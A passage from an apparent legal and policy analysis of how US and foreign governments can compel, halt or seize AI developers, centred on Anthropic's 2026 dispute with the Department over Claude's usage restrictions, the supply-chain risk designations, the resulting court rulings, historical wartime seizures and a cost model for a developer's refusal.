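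A developer shouldn't count on the act lapsing, because the government still uses it. Trump used it in June to boost weapon supplies after the war with Iran depleted them, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). A separate 1948 law with no expiry date also lets the president place priority orders for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them.

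The main renewal bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act until 2031. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's threat, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The House also included a renewal through 2031 in its annual defence bill, which it passed 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

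The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) doesn't mention AI in its changes to Title I. It does list AI among the fields that a new advisory subcommittee on emerging technology should consider studying. That subcommittee would analyse how such technologies could help national defence, and would have no authority over orders to developers. The bill would therefore leave open whether the president can order a developer to drop a usage policy or retrain a model.

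Several of the bill's general changes would still affect a developer:

- The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The president could act only where "necessary" for national defence, and no longer where merely "appropriate".
- Agencies could waive or revise their regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". The definition comes from the law on foreign investment, where it covers many export-controlled technologies. If an AI model fell within it, an agency might try to set aside the grounds for refusal in § 700.13.
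- A company could challenge an action under the act only in the Washington appeals court.

The last change would matter a great deal to Anthropic, because it would have to challenge a Title I order directly in the court that upheld its designation.

The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency for some uses of Title I. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict the president considerably. But the new condition is in section 101(b), alongside the existing limits on controlling the civilian market, so it may not apply to an order that only secures a model for the Department. Presidents often declare national emergencies, and a president at war could easily declare one.

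### An order to stop

Export controls let the government prevent companies from sending technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. They can force a developer to withdraw a model it wants to keep selling.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose shutdown Masnick described. Both were back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts the withdrawal and argues that the government's new ways of controlling releases amount in practice to a licensing system.

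The Commerce Department also administers rated orders, so a single department can tell a developer to supply one customer and cut off another. Wilfully defying a stop order, which is an export violation, can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year for refusing a rated order. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves a developer with fewer arguments in court.

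A stop order can take effect at once on a hosted model. It can't switch off a copy already delivered to a foreign army's own data centre, but it can stop new versions, repairs and licence renewals.

A foreign customer therefore has to judge the developer's home government as well as the developer. An American company might sincerely promise to keep supplying a foreign ministry throughout a war, but the US government can override that promise within hours. The developer's threat to withdraw becomes more credible if the US government also wants the customer cut off, because an export order would make the decision for the company and spare it much of the blame.

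### Britain and China

A developer or customer outside the United States faces other laws. In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when war or another emergency threatens serious damage. Under these regulations it can requisition property, with or without compensation, and create offences punishable by up to three months in prison. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven, though the government can make new ones. It didn't use these powers even in the coronavirus pandemic. They would be much better suited to requisitioning a data centre in Britain than to making a Californian company keep supplying its model.

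Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government order communications companies to maintain the technical ability to hand over users' data. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud storage. Apple then stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to British users. A foreign company can sometimes respond to an order by withdrawing the product, but this is harder for a company whose headquarters, staff and servers are in the country.

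China's powers are broader. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the state has ordered mobilisation, companies and individuals must accept the lawful requisition of civilian resources, in return for compensation. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, whether or not mobilisation has been ordered. Unlike § 700.13, neither law lists grounds on which a company may refuse, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to persuade a court to suspend an order while the case is heard. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so the army could keep using those models without ordering anyone to supply them.

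## Seizure of firms that refused

If a developer refuses an order to supply its model, the government may try to take over the developer's property and run the model itself. US presidents took over factories, railways and shops in both world wars, usually because of a labour dispute. President Truman tried to do the same with the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court stopped him. The best-known cases show how a government runs a company against its owners' wishes, but none of those owners objected to how the military used their products.

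### Four takeovers

In August 1918 the National War Labor Board, which settled disputes in war industries, ruled that workers at the gun maker Smith & Wesson could form unions. It also told the company to reinstate workers it had dismissed in breach of the ruling, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Workers Allowed to Form Unions*. The company refused, calling the board's approach a "fantastic method" in a letter to the Secretary of War quoted in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*. The government took over the factory on 13 September, according to American Rifleman's *A Look Back At The Smith & Wesson Model 1917*. A government-backed corporation then ran it until early 1919, after the war had ended. A post on a collectors' forum, *S&W 1917 vs. Colt 1917*, says that revolver deliveries barely changed, though this is thin evidence.

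The legal basis for seizing Smith & Wesson was uncertain. A 1916 law let the president seize a plant whose owner refused to fill military orders, but the company had refused to accept a labour ruling. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that President Wilson, in all eleven of his industrial seizures, "acted, or at least purported to act" under laws passed by Congress.

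In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, workers at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike over pay. The company itself had not refused anything. It was building about 20 per cent of the country's military aircraft, according to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official Army history (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959). President Roosevelt sent in the Army on 9 June, relying on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The strikers went back to work, and the Army left on 2 July.

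Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order and retail company, defied the government twice. In early 1944 it refused to extend its contract with a union that it said no longer represented most of the workers. A new labour board ordered the extension, the company refused again, and the workers went on strike. On 26 April, 30 soldiers marched into the headquarters, as the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* recounts. The next day, soldiers carried the company's head, Sewell Avery, out of the building. The Commerce Department held the business for about two weeks, until the union won a new election.

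The company then rejected the board's terms for a new contract, and the Army took over on 28 December. Avery's managers would not cooperate, so the Army seized the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. It also took over sites outside the dispute that the business needed to operate. The government relied on a 1943 law that covered labour disputes at facilities producing goods useful to the war. A district judge ruled the seizure illegal, reasoning that a retailer did not produce anything. The Army stayed while the government appealed, and an appeals court reversed the ruling in June 1945. The Army returned the business in October, after the war, and the Supreme Court then set aside the appeals court's judgment as moot.

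The steel seizure came during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952, and a few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge as his operating managers, and Truman's order let the companies keep collecting revenue and paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ended the seizure on 2 June, after 55 days, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

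### Strikes and refusals

The US government took over companies during labour disputes more than four dozen times in the Second World War, according to Lawfare. Fairchild and Grossman group the Army's takeovers by whether management or strikers had defied the government. Management had defied it at Montgomery Ward and at two military suppliers, Air Associates and S. A. Woods, while the other group includes strikes at North American Aviation, at leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, and at textile mills in Fall River.

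Even these managements had refused labour terms, not military orders. S. A. Woods was making shells at full capacity when the Army seized its plant. A table attached to the U.S. Supreme Court's steel decision lists a closer example of a failure to supply. Liberty Ordnance, a Connecticut company, failed to deliver field guns because of money trouble and other difficulties, and in January 1918 the government turned its plant over to the American Can Company. This case still differs from that of an AI developer enforcing its usage policy, which would be able to supply its model but unwilling to.

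Most seizures grew out of labour disputes, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the government seized an AI company. When the Army took over S. A. Woods, it was enforcing a ruling the workers wanted, so they had good reason to keep working. If a developer refuses to support mass surveillance, many of its engineers may agree with the refusal and so have less reason to keep working after a seizure.

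The law, however, may make a developer's refusal easier for the government to deal with than a labour dispute. Most of the main seizure laws, including those still in force, apply when a company refuses a government order. Wilson and Roosevelt had to interpret these laws broadly, or act without them, to deal with labour disputes. If a developer refused a valid order and the president seized its property, he or she would be using the laws for their original purpose.

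The prospect of seizure may also be enough to change a company's mind. In July 1941 the ammunition maker Western Cartridge was resisting a ruling in favour of a union, and the War Department told its head of ordnance to prepare to take over the plant. By the end of the month the company had conceded enough to avert a strike, though Fairchild and Grossman don't establish that it knew of the preparations.

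### What the steel case decided

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such a power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants in labour emergencies. Black added that the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production.

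Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and called one statute's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman lost partly because he had bypassed the powers Congress had given him.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote an opinion that sorts presidential actions into three categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to an AI developer.

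| Position of Congress | Strength of the president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorised the action | Greatest: his own powers plus those Congress has given him | He seizes a developer's facility after it refuses an order under a seizure law, and meets every condition in that law |
| Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain: he has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | He takes a copy of the weights, and a court finds that Congress has never dealt with such property |
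| The action conflicts with the will of Congress | Weakest: his own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter | He seizes the facility but skips a notice to Congress that the law requires |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such problems. He wrote that if Congress had authorised a seizure, courts would presume strongly in its favour and allow it "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation". The decision therefore protects a developer from a president who acts without a statute or ignores a statute's conditions, but gives much less protection against one who follows a seizure law.

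### The seizure powers that remain

Three such laws in the U.S. Code could matter to an AI developer: *Utilization of industry*, *Industrial mobilization* and *Procurement of ships and material during war*.

| Law | When it applies | What the owner must have refused or failed to do | What the president may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | In peace or war, if national security requires prompt delivery | Fill an order for the armed forces as the president specifies | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of the owner |
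| 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | In war, or when war is imminent | Fill a government order, give it priority or charge a reasonable price | A plant that makes military supplies or could readily do so |
| 50 U.S.C. § 82 | In war | Fill a Navy order for ships or war material, or give it priority | All or part of a factory |

Section 3816 is probably the greatest threat to a developer because it doesn't require a war. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 decision, Justice Jackson cited it, under its old number, as one of the options President Truman had not used. Wilful refusal to comply is a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, a harsher penalty than the one for defying a Title I order.

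The section also covers a plant that the president decides "can be readily converted" to make what he wants. Rozenshtein's distinction between an existing model and a retrained one may therefore help a developer less here than under Title I. The government could point to Claude Gov here too.

A developer could still contest a seizure on several grounds. Section 3816 applies to "articles or materials" and, unlike the Defense Production Act, does not mention services. A weights file delivered on a disk might be an article, but hosted access looks much more like a service. Congress must also have authorised the purchase "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", or for the nuclear weapons programme. The Department could point to its own budget, but the developer could reply that civilian agencies and businesses use the same model. The two Montgomery Ward rulings suggest that judges might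 also disagree about whether software development is "production".

Orders that would cost more than $25 million also take time, because the president must notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Either house can block the order during that time. If the Department had given notice on 27 February 2026, the day its deadline for Anthropic expired, it could not have placed such an order before 28 April. It might have tried to split the purchase into smaller orders to avoid the wait, but a court might have rejected that as an evasion.

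Section 4882 has no such waiting period, but it requires a war or an imminent one. It does not define "imminent" or require a declaration of war, and Congress has not declared war since 1942. A president whose forces were already fighting abroad could reasonably argue that the section applied.

Other wartime powers have expired. Roosevelt's main seizure laws, passed in 1940 and 1943, lapsed soon after the Second World War. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials urgently needed for defence if he had exhausted other reasonable means of getting them, even if the owner had not refused an order. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. That power would have suited a government that wanted a developer's chips or weights. If a president now took a copy of the weights without statutory authority, the developer could argue that Congress had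 once granted a similar power and deliberately let it end.

### Paying for what it takes

The Fifth Amendment duty to pay "just compensation" also applies to temporary seizures. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas wrote that the government must pay even if it holds a plant for only a week or a month. Sections 3816 and 4882 provide for a fair rental for a seized plant.

Compensation doesn't let the owner keep the property. Under several older seizure laws, the government paid an owner who disputed the president's valuation 75 per cent of it at once and left the owner to sue for the rest. As with the government's use of copyrighted work, a developer might win money without regaining control of its model.

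Compensation would be hard to calculate. Unlike the owner of a factory occupied by the Army, a developer could still use its weights after the government took a copy, so the government would say that it had taken only the equivalent of a licence. At the rate of Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Department, six months' use might cost up to $50 million. Anthropic could answer that the government had also taken its trade secrets, and that a leak could destroy a business worth far more.

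That difficulty might help the developer get a quick ruling. In the steel case, the Court decided the question early partly because the damage from the seizure would be hard to measure. It also doubted that the companies could recover money for an unlawful seizure. A developer could make both points when asking a judge to stop officials from copying its weights.

### What seizing an AI developer would yield

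An AI developer's assets are easier to separate than those of a steel mill, which is useful only on its site and with its workers. Each of the developer's assets gives the government something different.

| Asset | What the government gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The current model, on any suitable computers it controls | Better versions, and possibly the keys or software needed to run this one |
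| The data centre | Chips, power and a running service that the developer can no longer switch off | Staff to operate it, and any servers abroad |
| The keys | The means to decrypt locked weights and renew expiring licences | Any shares of the keys held outside its reach |
| The staff | Nothing it can seize; it has to persuade or hire them | The knowledge of those who leave |

Seizing the weights would have given the Department little in February 2026, since it already had copies of Claude. The weights would be worth much more to an agency that had relied on hosted access, because it could then keep a model that the developer could otherwise withdraw. Seized weights would also be hard to return. When the Supreme Court ended the steel seizure after 55 days, the companies got their mills back. Officials who seized a developer's weights could copy them on the first day and still have a copy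 after losing in court.

**The data centre** may not belong to the developer, since developers often rent their computers from cloud companies. Section 3816 lets the president take a facility "of such person", meaning whoever refused the order. The government might therefore have to place a separate order with the cloud company, which could well comply. The government has taken a building for another company's use before. From December 1917 to the end of 1919, it held a carpet company's plant in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that a cartridge maker could use it.

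**The keys** to any off switch the developer has built would let officials renew the licences themselves. The Army's seizure of Montgomery Ward's records shows that officials will take information as well as buildings when they need it to run a business. They still could not seize a key share that was held abroad or had already been destroyed.

### Whether the staff would stay

A cloud company or contractor can run a frozen model, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Gov. Training a better one requires researchers who understand the developer's data, code and methods, and they could resign, as they could under a Title I order. After a seizure, the developer would therefore seem more able to withhold new versions than to stop the current model.

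Most of the companies seized during the war cooperated, and the War Department ran them through their existing managers. Fairchild and Grossman judge seizure "an unqualified success" as a way of keeping up production. But the managers were usually keeping their own businesses going, and the workers were making the same goods as before, not being asked to build something they objected to.

S. A. Woods is a better test because its owners would not cooperate. The Army took over its plants in August 1942 and soon brought in the Murray Company, a Texas maker of cotton-processing machinery, which ran them until August 1945. Murray had drawings, machines and a willing workforce, and the plants were already making the product. This supports the claim that outsiders could run a frozen model, but it gives little evidence about whether they could design the next one.

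Air Associates, which made aircraft parts, is an example of how replacing managers can hurt production. The Army seized the company in October 1941 after its managers defied two labour boards, and pressed its directors to replace the managers. The Army returned the plant in late December with a union contract in place. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it recovered only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. Other factors may have contributed, but knowledge of the business seems to have mattered even in a fairly routine factory.

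The government also struggled to keep workers in their jobs. In 1918 Wilson threatened strikers in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with a year's ban from employment and the loss of their exemption from military service, according to a report in Papers Past. In early 1945 men who left essential work risked being drafted into the Army. Even so, some 300,000 workers left the most essential jobs in January and February, according to a journalist whom Fairchild and Grossman cite. The War Department wanted a law to make civilians do war work, but Congress never passed one. The United States now has no draft in operation, so the government couldn't threaten to draft a researcher without new legislation.

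Some researchers would stay anyway, because they disagreed with the company's refusal, needed the salary or believed that leaving would endanger soldiers. The government could also ask another AI company to do what Murray did. That company's staff would know how to train large models, and the seized weights and code would give them a starting point. But a competitor that could improve Claude could usually supply its own model instead, with less delay and no lawsuit over seized property. Seizure is therefore most useful to a government that needs the current model for a few months and has no comparable replacement.

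## What refusing costs the developer

The US government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make other customers stop too, although Hegseth said that the company would keep serving the Department during a phase-out of up to six months. The government did not seize Anthropic's property or carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The consequences for Anthropic are the best available evidence of C, the cost that a developer must weigh against V, the value it places on stopping a forbidden use.

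### The two restrictions

The Department used Claude for about two years under terms that forbade some uses, and it raised no security concern about those terms. In autumn 2025 it began discussing a new deployment on its GenAI.mil platform and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by the Department and its contractors. Anthropic's terms for military work already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

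Anthropic gave different reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons and to surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but make the worry about surveillance more serious.

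The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, the restrictions on these two uses would have blocked nothing the Department planned to do. The dispute was mainly about who would decide doubtful cases and whether a supplier should have any say in them.

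### The directives and designations

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave agencies like the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred an airline that carried soldiers from using Claude in its call centre.

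Civilian agencies obeyed within days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders, and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls to block its staff from using Claude.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The supporting memorandum by Under Secretary Michael was dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also the Department's negotiator with Anthropic. Under the Department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence.

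### What the two laws cover

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that hostile states and others could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the government.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
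|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the supplier loses | Work on the Department's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Sales of information technology to the agency, directly or through its contractors |
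| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Before 2026 the government had never publicly designated a company under § 3252, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

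Neither law authorizes everything the government did on 27 February. Section 3252 does not let the Secretary stop other agencies from using a product, or stop military contractors from using it in unrelated work. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on commercial dealings. Until a court blocked the ban, though, contractors had to assume the Department might enforce it by quietly giving their next contract to someone else.

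### Four rulings

Suppliers must go to different courts under the two laws, so Anthropic had to win in both to clear its name. It won in California but lost in Washington.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspends both directives and the § 3252 designation |
| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | California | Strikes down the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban, and rules against most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's order |
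| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the § 4713 designation by two votes to one |

Judge Lin's March injunction restored the status quo from before 27 February, but it did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

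In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them as finding that the balance favoured the government. They also thought the extent of the company's financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The judges were deciding who should bear the risk during the lawsuit, so the § 4713 designation stayed in force until it ended.

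### Sabotage and trust

Judge Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she saw no connection between doing so and the sabotage Congress meant to address. The government argued that the company's hostile statements to the press, and an executive's question about one military operation, showed that it might commit sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin called this an unexplained leap. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

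The remaining justification was distrust. Lin found nothing specific to Anthropic behind it except that the company had asked questions and defended its refusal in public. She reasoned that the statute's conditions would mean nothing if the Secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

The Washington majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that they read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which denies the user a function, and the judges held that this counted as manipulation even if the company's intentions were noble. Anthropic had argued that it cannot access a copy of the model after delivery. The judges answered that it shapes each new version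 and that the Department can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

The two courts did not contradict each other about sabotage. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to.

The majority reads the definition too broadly. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them could meet it. Which developers are designated then depends on the Secretary's judgement, and the majority was willing to defer to that. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already suggested that unpredictable technology and a lack of trust in the supplier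 might be enough to justify a designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court in Washington therefore gave considerable weight to the distrust that Lin had rejected as a legal ground.

### Free speech

Anthropic also argued that the government had punished it for its views. Both courts accepted that its public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech had caused the harm.

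Lin relied largely on what officials had written. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The private negotiations had stayed polite, and Michael was still pursuing a deal the day after the designation. Lin concluded that officials might have quietly signed a contract with Anthropic after making a public example of it.

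The majority relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department gave it a large agreement in July 2025. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after Anthropic had refused the contract term. The majority dismissed the insults in Hegseth's post as a poor guide to whether the decision was lawful.

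The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memorandum also gives both reasons. The burden of proof may therefore have mattered. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The majority instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

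Schelling advised making commitments in public, where retreat is embarrassing. If Lin was right about the motive, Anthropic's public stand made its punishment more likely, but if the majority was right, a silent refusal would have hurt the company just as much.

### Less intrusive measures and notice

Both laws let the Secretary exclude a supplier only if milder measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that Hegseth had asserted that none were, without explaining why, and that his letters to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that § 3252 requires. An obvious alternative was to use the ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered.

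The government's best answer was that if the Department had ended only its own agreement, Claude would have remained inside products that other companies sold to the Department. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules offer some ways to deal with it. The majority, however, accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

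The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* argued that the 2018 law defines risk in technical, operational terms and puts reducing a risk ahead of banning a product. A narrower order might, for example, have barred Claude from weapons and command systems but left it in office software.

The courts also differed over Anthropic's right to a hearing before the designation took effect. Lin held that the company should have had one, because the Department had misunderstood how Claude works and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. The majority thought the need for speed justified holding it afterwards. The Department sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that an earlier challenge would have made no difference, since this one had failed. A developer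 in the same position can therefore expect to lose the business before it can contest the decision.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. Because she found no authority for the designation, she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, but the passages Bot Mutiny quotes show that she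 held the opposite.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own words describe different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the three judges or the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also complains that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required.

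The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. At a rehearing, Anthropic would still have to persuade a majority of the court.

### What remains in force

| Measure | Position after the September ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Judge Lin's judgment stops most of the agencies in the case from carrying it out |
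| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Void |
| § 3252 designation | Void |
| § 4713 designation | In force |

The Department therefore does not buy from Anthropic, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Department. They may use it in work for other customers, and civilian agencies may keep buying it. The trade news site MeriTalk described the same division after the April ruling, and later decisions have not changed it. The discount that civilian agencies received on Claude in October shows that the government-wide ban has lost much of its force. Both judgments could still change, and Bot Mutiny cites a Wired report that the appeals could last for years.

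### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Department. It put the total effect on its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". Its agreement with the Department was worth up to $100 million a year, so even if "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, the retaliation would have cost 20 times as much as the lost contract.

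These are forecasts by a company that was asking a court for protection, so it had a reason to make them large, but the early evidence was consistent with them. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the measures, many of them alarmed. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members were losing contracts and did not know which rules applied to products built with help from Anthropic's models.

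The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the measures. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had been in place for most of that time. Growth also doesn't rule out a loss. If a company's revenue rises from $5 billion to $10 billion in a year but would have reached $12 billion without the measures, they have cost it $2 billion in revenue.

Anthropic's later history suggests that it could bear the penalty that survived. On 19 November 2026 it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic complained the designation had damaged its reputation ahead of the offering. Investors bought the shares knowing that the § 4713 designation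 was in force. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without it, or what would have happened if Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had lasted.

Parts of the government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April 2026, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. A developer with a product few others can match has some protection against a complete boycott, even under an official designation.

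Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it was willing to lose business to keep its two restrictions. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he would designate the company and cut it off from other agencies and from the Department's partners. Amodei refused two days later, so Anthropic either valued the restrictions more than the business it stood to lose or expected the courts to reduce the loss.

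### A smaller developer

Most developers have less money than Anthropic and fewer customers outside defence. For them, the chance of a designation can decide whether to refuse at all. Let K be the value of the disputed contract, D the total loss if the government designates the developer, and q the chance that it will. Then:

C = K + q × (D − K)

In this invented example, a developer earns $48 million a year, 60 per cent of it from the Department and its contractors. The Department demands that it drop a limit from a contract worth $5 million a year. A designation would cost the developer 75 per cent of its defence-related revenue, the middle of Anthropic's range, so D is $21.6 million. Keeping the limit is worth $8 million to the developer.

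| Chance of designation | Expected cost of refusing, over a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $5.2 million | Refuse, since V exceeds C |
| 50 per cent | $13.3 million | Give in |

Before 2026 a developer could reasonably have treated q as close to zero. The September ruling raises it for every AI supplier to the Department, because refusing a term that the Department considers essential can now lead to lawful exclusion. CCIA sees the decision as creating uncertainty for contractors generally. The Department can put pressure on other suppliers without designating a second company, as long as they believe it might.

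The expected cost also leaves out the risk of running out of money. Say the developer spends the $4 million a month it earns and has $10 million in the bank. A designation would cost it $1.8 million a month, so its savings would last about 170 days. Anthropic waited 200 days for the Washington court to rule against its petition. The smaller developer could last longer by laying off staff, but its legal bills would use up some of the money saved.

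A little-known supplier of image-analysis software could not count on the support Anthropic has received in court. The docket lists briefs on Anthropic's side from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google.

V may also be lower if several competitors could do the same work. The exception is a specialist whose model nobody else can supply, but the Department would then have more reason to use its powers of compulsion.

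A developer can reduce q by turning down military work before any contractor has built its model into a product, because the Department then has nothing to remove and little reason to designate the developer. The danger is greatest for a developer that has become important to military work and then objects to new terms, as Anthropic did. A small developer that cares about a limit should therefore settle it before the first sale.

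### Who should decide

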